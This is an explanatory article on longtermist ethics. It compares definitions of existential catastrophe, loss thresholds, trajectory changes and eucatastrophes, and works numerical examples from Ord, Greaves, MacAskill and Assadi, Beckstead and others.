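Ord considers this a serious challenge for many proposed enhancements. He thinks the most likely exceptions involve lock-in. If humanity's guiding values were about to become permanent, improving them beforehand could make a difference that nobody could make later.

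Reducing existential risk meets the challenge more easily, since an existential catastrophe is by definition permanent. So although the safety project and the 1.25% enhancement are worth the same, it is much easier to believe that the safety project would have the effect assumed in the formula.

However, an improvement can be valuable in expectation without being certain to last. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that nobody else would ever have introduced the reform, that chance alone is worth 1,000 units, five times as much as having the reform 200 years early. The reform's expected value then depends mostly on a small probability that is very hard to estimate.

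### Uncertain futures and mixed effects

Ord's formulas compare one definite future with another, but people face a range of possible futures. He says the framework needs to be extended to cover this. Suppose there is a 90% chance that humanity lasts 1,000 years and a 10% chance that it lasts a billion, with the average year equally good in both cases. The expected length of the future is then about 100 million years. Using the most likely length, 1,000 years, in the formula for an enhancement would underestimate the enhancement's expected value by a factor of about 100,000.

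Uncertainty can make the expected length of humanity's future infinite, even though humanity is certain to end. This happens if the chance of surviving a given number of years is inversely proportional to that number, so that humanity is half as likely to last two billion years as one billion. Every expected value in the comparison would then be infinite too. Ord is optimistic that mathematicians' methods for comparing infinite quantities could resolve some of these problems, but he does not work out the details in the chapter.

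Real projects also rarely cause just one of the four changes. Research policy, for example, moves some fields ahead of others, and the order in which advances arrive may matter more than how soon they do. Getting a vaccine technology before the engineered virus it protects against could reduce extinction risk, and moral progress could lead to better values becoming permanent. The value of such side effects grows with the length of the future, while the value of getting everything a little sooner does not. Ord therefore thinks that work on progress could do more long-term good than work on existential risk only if it had such effects.

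## How large a loss must be to count as existential

When Ord compared progress with safety, he treated the future after an existential catastrophe as worth nothing. That is about right for extinction, but a permanent tyranny might leave 2% of the future's value, or 20%, or 60%. If the loss is small enough, it counts as a non-existential trajectory change instead of an existential catastrophe. The threshold depends on how existential catastrophe is defined, and Greaves tests several definitions. To illustrate her tests, suppose humanity's future is worth 100 if nothing goes badly wrong.

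### Extinction

Greaves revises the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, because every species dies out eventually and worthy successors might replace ours. She writes "Earth-originating" because location doesn't matter in itself. If people moved to other planets and lived just as well there, an empty Earth would be no catastrophe. A flourishing alien civilisation elsewhere also wouldn't make up for the end of ours.

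Even the improved definition is too narrow. Climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing humanity's end any closer. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that prevents all rebellion through mass surveillance and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counted, the existential catastrophe would be the eruption, although the regime had already done most of the damage.

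Greaves keeps extinction as a yardstick and defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This works only if extinction would be enormously bad, so people who deny that need another yardstick. For instance, someone who thinks extinction would be no loss because humans harm so many animals could consider only the value of the human lives that extinction would prevent.

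### Loss of actual value

One definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. People could then estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe, but they could never be sure at the time whether one had occurred. For example, a dictatorship that seemed certain to last forever might collapse after ten years, in which case it was never an existential catastrophe.

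A stranger consequence is that a trivial act can count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help somebody across the road, and the delay changes which people meet and which children they have. A century later, a descendant of one of those children becomes a permanent world dictator. Greaves finds it only "arguably a little strange" to call your help an existential catastrophe. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help might just as easily have led to something similar, so the definition gives no one a reason to stop helping.

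Counting only the harm contained in the event itself would exclude the road-crossing, but it would also exclude the standard examples, because most of the harm done by extinction or a permanent tyranny comes afterwards. Another solution is to require that the harm follow predictably from the event. Greaves thinks it is then more natural to define catastrophes by their effect on expected value.

### Loss of expected value

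Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves turns this into an exact condition. Let *E* be the expected value of everything that will happen, judged before the event. Let *E*(C) be the expected value if the event C happens, and *E*(X) the expected value if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

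*E* − *E*(C) > α × (*E* − *E*(X)).

The left-hand side is the expected loss from the event. The bracket on the right is the value of humanity's whole future, and α is the fraction of that value that must be lost for the event to count as existential. Greaves says one might set α at 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

Subtracting *E*(X) leaves out any value that doesn't depend on humanity. If aliens in distant galaxies will produce 900 of 1,000 total units of value whatever happens here, human extinction would reduce the total by only a tenth, but it would destroy everything that humanity's survival adds. Ignoring the aliens and setting the value of immediate extinction at zero, an event that strikes a future worth 100 is existential if it leaves an expected value below 50 on the lower threshold, or below 10 on the higher one.

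Greaves tries out the idea on a case she calls Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Suppose that life under the regime is worth 2 in total and that a successful revolt would restore the full 100. After the takeover, the expected value of the future is

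0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98.

The takeover has destroyed 97.02 of the original 100, so it is an existential catastrophe by either threshold. It remains one even if the revolt succeeds, though Greaves would then say that an equally dramatic improvement, an existential eucatastrophe, had followed it. Under the definition based on actual value, people on the day of the takeover could say only that it was 99% likely to be an existential catastrophe.

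Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a later loss of the hope of escape as a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of the remaining expected value. With these numbers it would not be one, since the expected value falls only from 2.98 to 2, a loss of about a third. Losing hope would count at the 50% threshold only if life under the regime were worth less than about 1, because most of the remaining value would then lie in the chance of escape.

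### Bad events and bad news

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people with different evidence will assign different ones. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, the ones a person's evidence supports at a given time, but her Secret lock-in case shows how these can go wrong. In this case, a dictatorship has taken over the world. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to be free within their lifetimes. But the regime has powerful AI that makes it impossible to remove, and only the dictators' inner circle knows this.

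Suppose the public's evidence supports a 5% chance that the regime is permanent. If it is, the future is worth 2. If it isn't, people will soon recover and the future is worth 100. On that evidence the expected value is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 100 = 95.1.

Then somebody leaks proof that the regime is permanent. The expected value falls to 2, a drop of 98%. If *E*(C) means the expected value for someone who has learned that C happened, then the leak is an existential catastrophe.

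That seems wrong, just as it would be wrong to blame a scan for a patient's cancer. Greaves admits that the mistake might do no harm, since there is probably no way to make such a discovery less likely without also making good news less likely. She would still rather avoid it, so she calculates *E*(C) by asking how things would go if C happened, holding fixed whatever C doesn't cause. Philosophers call this counterfactual imaging. A leak can't make a regime permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 5% and the expected value at 95.1. The original takeover by a regime that nobody can remove does reduce the future's value, so it still counts.

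Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind instead. The chance of overthrowing the secret regime was almost zero from the start, whatever anyone believed, so again the catastrophe is the takeover, not the leak. These probabilities can't come from fundamental physics, because if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the actual future always had a probability of 1 and no event could lower its expected value. They would have to be the kind John F. Kennedy meant when he put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because it's unclear which science, or which everyday theory, should supply the objective ones.

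Evidential probabilities have their own disadvantage. If a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everyone has known about it ever since, the evidence in 2023 already includes it. Conditioning on the tyranny then leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't seem to count as a catastrophe. Greaves suggests that we could use the evidence available before the tyranny began.

A similar problem arises with catastrophes that people see coming. Suppose a takeover would leave a future worth 20 and is already 90% likely, and that the future is otherwise worth 100. The expected value is then

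0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28.

When the takeover comes, it destroys only 8 of the 28, or 29%, which is below both thresholds. If it had come as a complete surprise, it would have destroyed 80%. One could instead measure the loss using the evidence from before the danger arose, but then the answer may depend on how far back one goes.

### Loss of potential

Most writers on existential risk, including Bostrom and Ord, define an existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential. Greaves asks what "potential" could mean here.

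Humanity's potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But very little ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. A more practical problem arises if a regime takes over but leaves a slim chance of escape. The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, so on this definition the regime has destroyed no potential. Counting only realistic possibilities would presumably mean counting those with a high enough probability, so the definition would depend on probabilities after all.

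Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best course open to it. But many existential catastrophes would happen because people acted badly. If we assume that everyone, including dictators, will behave as well as possible, the definition excludes permanent tyrannies, which it ought to cover.

The escape hatch case shows that an event can be catastrophic just by making very good futures much less likely and very bad ones much more likely. Expected value is the standard measure of such a shift. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that the term "expected value" would be less confusing.

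Not everyone would accept this. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. Suppose people in a free and secure civilisation permanently lose interest in improving anything. The expected value of the future falls from 100 to 5, although nothing stops them from changing course. By Greaves's condition, whatever made them lose interest was an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks of potential as an ability could reply that these people still have the ability and are only wasting it. The distinction is real, but it matters little when deciding which futures to try to prevent, because the loss is 95 either way.

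### Why the loss must be permanent

Greaves's condition doesn't mention how long a loss must last. She illustrates the problem with a case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering", which she admits is unrealistic. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims outnumber all the people expected to live from 2200 onwards. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal.

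If the torture is worth −100, it cancels out a future worth 100, and the expected value falls to zero, as it would with extinction. This meets the condition, even though civilisation's prospects after 2200 are as good as ever. The real dangers that concern people who study existential risk would instead make the rest of humanity's future worse. To focus on those, Greaves adds "permanent" to her preferred definition.

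The sadist's harm is also permanent in one sense, because the total value from this century onwards will always be 100 lower than it would have been. Greaves needs a different sense, in which a loss is permanent if, at every later date, the future from that date on has lost a large fraction of its value. This is always true after extinction, but in the sadist's case it is not true from 2200 onwards.

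This requirement also rules out some extremely long-lasting losses. Suppose value would have been spread evenly over time, but a tyranny makes life worthless for the first 60% of humanity's remaining future, followed by a full recovery. Then 60% of that value is lost, and the tyranny lasts far longer than the tenth of the future that Ord requires for a lasting change. But it isn't an existential catastrophe in this sense, because people who live after the recovery have lost nothing.

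### Where to put the threshold

Bostrom says only that the loss must be "drastic". In *The precipice*, Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world "with little or no value". He deliberately leaves the thresholds vague, but in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says that an existential catastrophe must destroy most of humanity's potential and leave very little of it. In a footnote to his chapter on trajectories, he treats a tenth of the future's value as about the most that an existential catastrophe could leave, which corresponds to an α of about 90%.

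The choice of threshold matters for intermediate losses. A permanent loss of 60, which leaves 40, is existential if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. By Ord's standard, it would be a non-existential trajectory change, although it would be twelve times as large as the permanent 5% loss caused by the strong world government.

Convergence Analysis would add "the vast majority of" to Ord's definition, so that it isn't read as requiring the destruction of all potential. It classes smaller losses as non-existential, but warns that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant. A high threshold reserves the word "existential" for something close to the end of everything, while a lower one includes more of the losses that anybody would want to prevent. Greaves thinks it desirable for α to be vague, because the concept of an existential catastrophe is equally vague.

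*Beyond Existential Risk* questions whether people should concentrate on drastic losses. It recommends working on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. For a future worth 100, that is a change of 0.1, or 1/500 of Greaves's lower threshold.

The size of a loss also depends on how good the future would otherwise have been. Ord says that merely keeping civilisation in its present state for ever could be an existential catastrophe. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer at the time but may be much worse off for life. Suppose humanity will last equally long either way. If the average future year would have been 100 times as good as this one, keeping the world as it is would lose 99% of the future's value. If the average year would have been only one and a half times as good,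 the loss would be a third, which is not existential on either threshold. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore disagree about whether the same event was an existential catastrophe, even if they used the same α.

All these percentages assume that the future has an expected value. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) argues that this value may be undefined. It compares the future to the Pasadena game, an imaginary gamble with ever larger possible gains and losses, whose average depends on the order in which one adds them up. Wilkinson thinks that a strong enough extension of expected value theory can deal with such cases. But a theory could rank two futures without defining half of a future's value, and Greaves's condition requires such fractions.

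### Several smaller losses

A threshold causes another problem when losses follow one another. Suppose one event permanently destroys 30% of the future's value, and a later event permanently destroys 30% of what is left. The future is then worth

100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49.

Neither event is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold, but together they destroy 51% of the value. The table lists them alongside the earlier cases.

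| Event | Value before | Value after | Share lost | Existential at 50%? | Existential at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with a narrow escape hatch | 100 | 2.98 | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| Later loss of all hope of escape | 2.98 | 2 | 33% | No | No |
| Permanent loss of 60 | 100 | 40 | 60% | Yes | No |
| First loss of 30% | 100 | 70 | 30% | No | No |
| Second loss of 30% | 70 | 49 | 30% | No | No |
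| Both 30% losses as a single event | 100 | 49 | 51% | Yes | No |

Even small losses can add up in this way. Fourteen successive losses of 5% leave the future with about 49% of its original value, and 69 successive losses of 1% leave it with just under 50%. Passing the 90% threshold takes seven successive losses of 30%.

Whether an existential catastrophe has happened can therefore depend on how we divide history into events. A new dictator might abolish elections and the free press in a single decree, or in two decrees a year apart. The world could end up in the same condition either way, but perhaps only the single decree would cause a large enough loss to count as existential.

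Ord defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event, not "any combination of events that is bad in sum", in a passage that Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She thinks this view of existential risk from AI overlooks the serious possibility that many lesser harms, such as disinformation, manipulation and mass surveillance, could gradually weaken political and economic institutions until a modest shock caused a collapse from which civilisation never recovered.

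In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the harms make one another worse and lead to a collapse that Ord too would call existential. The scenario is still a problem for a threshold, because the events leading to the collapse can each fall below it. Suppose a collapse would leave nothing, and each of five disruptions adds 15 percentage points to its probability. The expected value of the future falls from 100 to 85, 70, 55, 40 and 25. The largest proportional fall is the last, at 37.5%, so none of the disruptions is existential on either threshold. Then a modest shock sets off the collapse and destroys the remaining 25. By Greaves's condition, the shock is the existential catastrophe, although three quarters of the expected value had already been lost. Someone who worked only on preventing events above the threshold would have ignored all five disruptions.

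Ord allows for catastrophes that unfold slowly. For climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which might come long before the worst effects. But if the chance of recovery declines gradually, it may not disappear at any single point.

Existential catastrophes differ from smaller permanent losses in degree. If the future could be worth 100, a loss of 49 can last as long as a loss of 51 and have the same kind of cause. If α, the share of that value that must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential, is 50%, only the loss of 51 is existential. But eliminating a 1% chance of losing 51 is worth 0.51, and eliminating a 1% chance of losing 49 is worth nearly as much, 0.49.

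## Ways of dividing trajectory changes into existential and non-existential

If a permanent loss of 49 is nearly as bad as a permanent loss of 51, a line between them is worth drawing only if it serves a purpose. Writers have drawn it in different places for different purposes, so "trajectory change" includes extinction in some of their work and excludes it in the rest.

### Counting extinction as a trajectory change

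Beckstead uses "trajectory change" most broadly. He counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change and losing the dolphins as a much smaller one. A single term for the whole range suited his aim of extending Bostrom's argument to lasting changes in general. He didn't need a threshold between existential and non-existential changes because his argument applies in the same way on both sides of it.

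In the reply printed with Beckstead's post, Bostrom points out that many trajectory changes count as existential catastrophes, since getting permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" is one. He and Beckstead therefore agree that extinction and permanent tyranny are both trajectory changes and existential catastrophes. They differ over how much attention to give to lasting changes that are not drastic.

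In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) divide trajectory changes by whether AI affects the likelihood of a global catastrophe, the likelihood of extinction, or whether important features of the world become locked in for an extremely long time. They add a final category for "other kinds of 'trajectory change'", such as the elimination of all disease. The categories overlap, since a robust totalitarian regime could be both a global catastrophe and a lock-in, but this does little harm because the aim of a survey is to cover everything.

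The EA Forum page on trajectory change defines it as a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future, and lists existential risk reduction as an example. William Kiely commented on the EA Forum that risk reduction doesn't seem to fit this definition. If humanity would have survived anyway, a safety project leaves the value of every future year unchanged. The definition works better if "value" means expected value. Reducing the risk of imminent extinction by one percentage point raises the expected value of every later year, provided those years would be good.

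### Keeping survival separate

In a list of research questions about longtermism, the Forethought Foundation asks whether existential risk reduction should come first or whether people might do better to focus on trajectory changes. The foundation describes trajectory changes as smaller but very persistent improvements to total value at every time. The question would make no sense if risk reduction were itself a trajectory change, so the narrower meaning of "trajectory change" is the useful one here. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) also lists extinction and other catastrophic risks under a separate heading from trajectory changes.

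The Foundation groups trajectory changes with other ways of making the future better "conditional on the survival of the human race". Ending an otherwise permanent tyranny would fit that description, since the human race could survive under the tyranny. But it would hardly be a "smaller" improvement, so it is unclear which side of the Foundation's question it belongs on.

MacAskill, in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment on Ord's chapter, draws a sharper line using Ord's equation, in which the value of the future is its average value per year, *v̄*, multiplied by its length, *T*. He calls increasing *T* "ensuring civilisational survival" and increasing *v̄* "effecting a positive trajectory change". If a permanent tyranny lasted as long as a free civilisation would have, all its harm would come from lowering *v̄*, so it would be a trajectory change even if it destroyed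 98% of the future's value.

MacAskill separates the length of humanity's future, *T*, from its average value, *v̄*, for two reasons. First, people's other beliefs may make one far more important than the other. Someone who thinks the future will be bad on balance, for example, should care more about improving it than prolonging it, while someone who expects nearly every surviving civilisation to end up with the same good values should care more about survival. Second, he thinks *T* is likely to be very small or very large, because humanity will plausibly either die out within the next thousand years or last for billions, whereas *v̄* could fall anywhere between the best and worst possible. A focus on "drastic" changes therefore makes sense for *T* but not for *v̄*.

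*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* raises a related objection to the word "existential". A civilisation might spread through space and last until the end of the universe, but with much less wellbeing than it could have had. Calling this an existential catastrophe seems odd because nothing has stopped existing, and it also forces people to decide how large the shortfall in wellbeing must be before the label applies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord keep the label for such cases but advise people to say "extinction risk" when that is what they mean.

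Length and average are separate factors in the equation, but a change in length can also change the average. Suppose each of the next 100 years is worth 10 units, and each year after that is worth 100 until humanity ends, a million years from now. If humanity instead dies out after a century, *T* falls to a ten-thousandth of its former size, but *v̄* also falls, from almost 100 to 10, because extinction comes before the better years. Kiely raises a different difficulty, using the example of a society that accepts lower welfare for a few decades to prepare better for existential risks. He would naturally call that a positive trajectory change, but it doesn't qualify on MacAskill's usage, as he understands it.

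### Existential eucatastrophes

All these divisions include a term for the largest losses, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord add one for the largest gains. They define an "existential eucatastrophe" as an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J.R.R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of such an event "existential hope", the counterpart of existential risk.

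Their main example is the origin of life, which may have enormously raised the expected value of the Earth's future. The appearance of multicellular life and of intelligence may have done so too, if neither was inevitable. In the example of the dictatorship with a small chance of escape, a successful revolt would raise the expected value of the future from 2.98 to 100, or about 34 times.

Whether avoiding a catastrophe counts as a eucatastrophe depends on how likely the catastrophe was. If it had a 90% chance of ending a future worth 100, avoiding it raises the expected value from 10 to 100. If it had only a 1% chance, avoiding it raises the expected value from 99 to 100, which is too small an increase to count as a eucatastrophe.

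Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that the term "eucatastrophe" is in a sense unnecessary on Bostrom's definition. His definition compares the world with the best it could achieve, so failing to bring about a eucatastrophe is already a catastrophe. They find it more natural to talk about things that happen. If life could have begun on a planet but never did, it is strange to call the billions of uneventful years a catastrophe.

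While some people try to identify and avert particular threats, others try to steer towards a world that is well prepared for whatever comes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe the second group as increasing existential hope.

### Sorting whole futures

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) classify complete paths into the future, whereas Ord's advancements, speed-ups, gains and enhancements are all changes from one path to another. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it expands beyond the Earth.

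"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" aims to found a field of study, and each class of trajectory draws on different existing research. For instance, demographers and economists already extrapolate current trends, while astrobiologists study what space travel might make possible. The paper argues that a status quo trajectory is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical changes. It also acknowledges that what counts as the status quo is debatable, since ordinary economic growth could make the world unrecognisable if it continued for long enough.

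A future can belong to more than one class, because a technological breakthrough might lead to a catastrophe or to the settlement of space. The classes also don't rank futures by value. A technological transformation might be wonderful or terrible, and the vertical axis of the graphs is unspecified so that people with different ethical theories can use them. Identifying which of these futures are existential catastrophes would require a theory of value and a threshold.

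The classes help to show what a choice of priorities depends on. Baum and colleagues consider, only as an illustration, a utilitarian who values welfare equally whenever it occurs. Reducing extinction risk could come first for this person if only extinction could change the long-term trajectory. Preventing other catastrophes could come first if they would permanently end advanced civilisation. Speeding up space settlement could come first if people could achieve it before a catastrophe struck. If present actions make no difference to the long-term trajectory, or nobody understands what difference they make, the best course may be to improve people's lives now. They complain that earlier writers chose among such priorities without much careful empirical study of the trajectories.

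### Whether a catastrophe happens, and everything else

In Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, Michael Aird sorts strategies by which probabilities they change. Most existential risk reduction lowers the chance of any existential catastrophe. A second group improves other aspects of the future, for example by making excellent futures more likely relative to merely "ok" ones, or especially awful catastrophes less likely relative to milder ones.

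Aird puts speeding up development and campaigning for better moral values in the second group. The group is large and mixed, but he was compiling an agenda for researchers, who need a category for every question. He asks how likely artificial intelligence is to cause good or bad "non-existential trajectory changes".

*Venn diagrams of existential, global and suffering catastrophes* compares three overlapping kinds of disaster. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation fully recovered.

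### Existential impact and trajectory impact

A single action can make catastrophe less likely and also change how good the future will be if none occurs, so *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, divides each action's effects into two parts.

They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it. The formula needs four quantities:

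- *P*(x) is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take the action.
- *P*(b) is the same probability in the baseline.
- *K*(x) is the expected value of the future if people take the action and no existential catastrophe occurs.
- *K*(b) is the same expected value in the baseline.

If a future after an existential catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value of taking the action is *P*(x) × *K*(x), and the expected value of the baseline is *P*(b) × *K*(b). The action's overall impact is the difference:

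*P*(x) × *K*(x) − *P*(b) × *K*(b).

Subtracting *P*(x) × *K*(b) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but lets us group the terms in pairs:

[*P*(x) × *K*(b) − *P*(b) × *K*(b)] + [*P*(x) × *K*(x) − *P*(x) × *K*(b)].

Taking out the common factor in each pair gives

overall impact = (*P*(x) − *P*(b)) × *K*(b) + *P*(x) × (*K*(x) − *K*(b)).

The first term is the existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing the value of the future if there is no catastrophe.

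MacAskill and Assadi call their example of the world government and the terrorist weapons Strong World Government. Let the baseline be to refuse the government, and write *K* for *K*(b). Without the government, the chance of avoiding extinction is 0.99. With it, the chance is 1, but the future is worth only 0.95*K*. The two impacts are

existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × *K* = +0.01*K*

trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95*K* − *K*) = −0.05*K*.

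The overall impact is −0.04*K*. Under Maxipok, only the first number counts. With both included, the government would be worth forming only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

The example assumes that terrorism is the only threat. If unrelated dangers left humanity with an 80% chance of survival, both impacts would shrink by a fifth, to +0.008*K* and −0.04*K*, and forming the government would still be a mistake.

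### What the formula leaves open

The formula values the extra safety at the old value of the future, and the change in the future's value at the new probability of survival. The reverse is just as good arithmetically:

overall impact = (*P*(x) − *P*(b)) × *K*(x) + *P*(b) × (*K*(x) − *K*(b)).

The two versions differ in where they put a cross term, (*P*(x) − *P*(b)) × (*K*(x) − *K*(b)), which arises only when both quantities change. MacAskill and Assadi's version includes it in the trajectory impact. In Strong World Government the term is only −0.0005*K*, and moving it to the existential impact makes that impact +0.0095*K* and the trajectory impact −0.0495*K*.

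With larger changes, the choice of version can determine which kind of impact seems to matter more. Suppose a peace settlement raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 20% to 80% and the value of a surviving future from 50 to 100. Expected value rises from 10 to 80, so the overall impact is 70. In the original version, 30 of this is existential and 40 is trajectory impact. In the reversed version, 60 is existential and 10 is trajectory impact. The settlement is equally good either way, so there is no point in arguing over which kind of impact is larger.

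An action can also have a negative trajectory impact without making any possible future worse. Suppose there is an 80% chance of survival and surviving futures are worth 100 on average. A safety project raises the chance to 90%, but in the cases where humanity survives only because of the project, it is reckless and builds a future worth only 50. The project adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 units of expected value. But it also lowers the average value of surviving futures to about 94.4, so the formula gives an existential impact of 10 and a trajectory impact of −5. Aird's list includes a question about this problem, which he phrases as "which world gets saved".

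The formula also leaves out efforts to make existential catastrophes less bad. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a permanent tyranny so cruel that the future would be worth −50, and a 90% chance of a future worth 100. A safeguard would make the tyranny less cruel but no less likely, raising the value of the future under it to −20. The expected value rises from 85 to 88, but both impacts are zero because neither *P* nor *K* has changed.

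One can repair this with a third term. Let *L*(x) and *L*(b) be the expected value of the future if an existential catastrophe occurs, with the action and in the baseline. Then

overall impact = (*P*(x) − *P*(b)) × (*K*(b) − *L*(b)) + *P*(x) × (*K*(x) − *K*(b)) + (1 − *P*(x)) × (*L*(x) − *L*(b)).

The last term is the value of making catastrophes less bad, which for the safeguard is 0.1 × 30 = 3. The first term also differs, because avoiding a catastrophe is worth more when the catastrophe would be worse than nothing. Preventing the cruel tyranny altogether would be worth 0.1 × 150 = 15 units, whereas the original formula gives 10.

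Even the longer formula depends on α, the threshold for an existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a milder tyranny that would leave a future worth 40 instead of 100. A constitutional reform would prevent it, raising expected value from 88 to 100. If α is 50%, the tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, and the reform has an existential impact of 0.2 × 60 = 12 and no trajectory impact. If α is 90%, the tyranny counts as one of the surviving futures. The reform then raises their average value from 88 to 100, so it has a trajectory impact of 12 and no existential impact.

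People use very different thresholds. In the discussion under *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been*, one participant guesses that most people would take "drastically" to mean a fall to 10% or less of the possible value. The same participant understands another to mean any fall of at least 10%, and would call a 10% loss a non-existential trajectory change.

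The threshold also affects how the formula applies to lock-in. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, suspects that most lock-ins that keep humanity from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value. Preventing them would then count as reducing existential risk even with α at 90%, leaving little for trajectory impact to cover.

### Grand challenges

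MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on grand challenges. An event qualifies if people's choices about it could shift expected value by 0.1% or more, a threshold they use instead of the existential one. Possible examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place as the world adapts to artificial general intelligence.

The terrorist threat in Strong World Government qualifies as a grand challenge because the decision about how to respond changes expected value by about 4%, forty times the cut-off. Under this definition, the size of a disaster matters only to the extent that people's decisions can change the outcome. An asteroid that nobody could deflect would not be a grand challenge, however deadly. A 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction would not be one either, even if people could eliminate it, because doing so would raise expected value by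 only about 0.01%.

This cut-off is far lower than any proposed for existential catastrophe, but several effects that each fall below it can together exceed 0.1%.

MacAskill and Assadi distinguish changing when a lock-in happens from improving its outcome. A temporary ban on claiming resources in space would postpone an irreversible decision, as would clauses that make major treaties lapse unless governments renew them. Spreading power among several countries, or encouraging moral debate before the decision, might improve what becomes permanent.

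### Five test cases

The table applies each scheme to five cases: extinction in the next century; a permanent tyranny that leaves a future worth 2 out of 100; Strong World Government; a successful revolt against a tyranny that had only a 1% chance of ending; and a safeguard that makes a possible tyranny less cruel but no less likely. None of the writers discusses all five, so most entries are inferences from their definitions.

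| Scheme | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Strong World Government | Successful revolt | Less cruel tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead | Extreme trajectory change | Extreme trajectory change | Trajectory change | Extreme trajectory change | Trajectory change |
| Clarke and Whittlestone | Extinction | Lock-in | Extinction and lock-in | End of a lock-in | Other trajectory change |
| Forethought Foundation | Not a trajectory change | Unclear | Only the 5% loss is a trajectory change | Unclear | Trajectory change |
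| MacAskill | Survival | Trajectory change | Both | Trajectory change | Trajectory change |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | Neither catastrophe nor eucatastrophe | Existential eucatastrophe | Neither catastrophe nor eucatastrophe |
| Baum and colleagues | Catastrophe trajectory | Catastrophe trajectory | Depends on how much life changes | Catastrophe trajectory, with recovery | Catastrophe trajectory, if the tyranny comes |
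| Convergence Analysis | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | Lower existential risk, worse future otherwise | Escape from existential catastrophe | Improvement in another aspect of the future |
| *Beyond Existential Risk* | Existential impact | Existential impact | +0.01*K* existential, −0.05*K* trajectory | Existential impact | Neither impact |

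## The argument that smaller lasting changes can matter as much

Bostrom's astronomical waste argument gives reducing existential risk priority over other kinds of trajectory change. Beckstead agrees with much of the argument, but in his 2013 post he divided it into six steps to show where he thinks it fails.

### The missing comparison

In summary, the steps are:

1. In expectation, humanity's future influence is astronomically large.
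2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically large too.
3. If the future is that valuable, what matters most is to maximise humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some of our actions reduce existential risk, in expectation, by an amount that isn't ridiculously small.
5. If maximising humanity's potential matters most, and some actions reduce existential risk by that much, then the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk.
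6. So the best thing to do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk.

Beckstead doubts step 5. The first three steps concern how much is at stake, and step 4 adds that people can reduce one kind of threat. It doesn't follow that reducing this threat is the best way to make the future more valuable. The size of the future doesn't determine which way is best, because it multiplies the value of every lasting improvement. If the future turns out to be worth ten times as much as we thought, preventing extinction is worth ten times as much, but so is making the whole future 1% better.

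Bostrom did compare existential risk reduction with two alternatives, faster development and ordinary good works. Beckstead makes similar comparisons in his thesis and gets the same result. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion. The expected length of the future is then at least

1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

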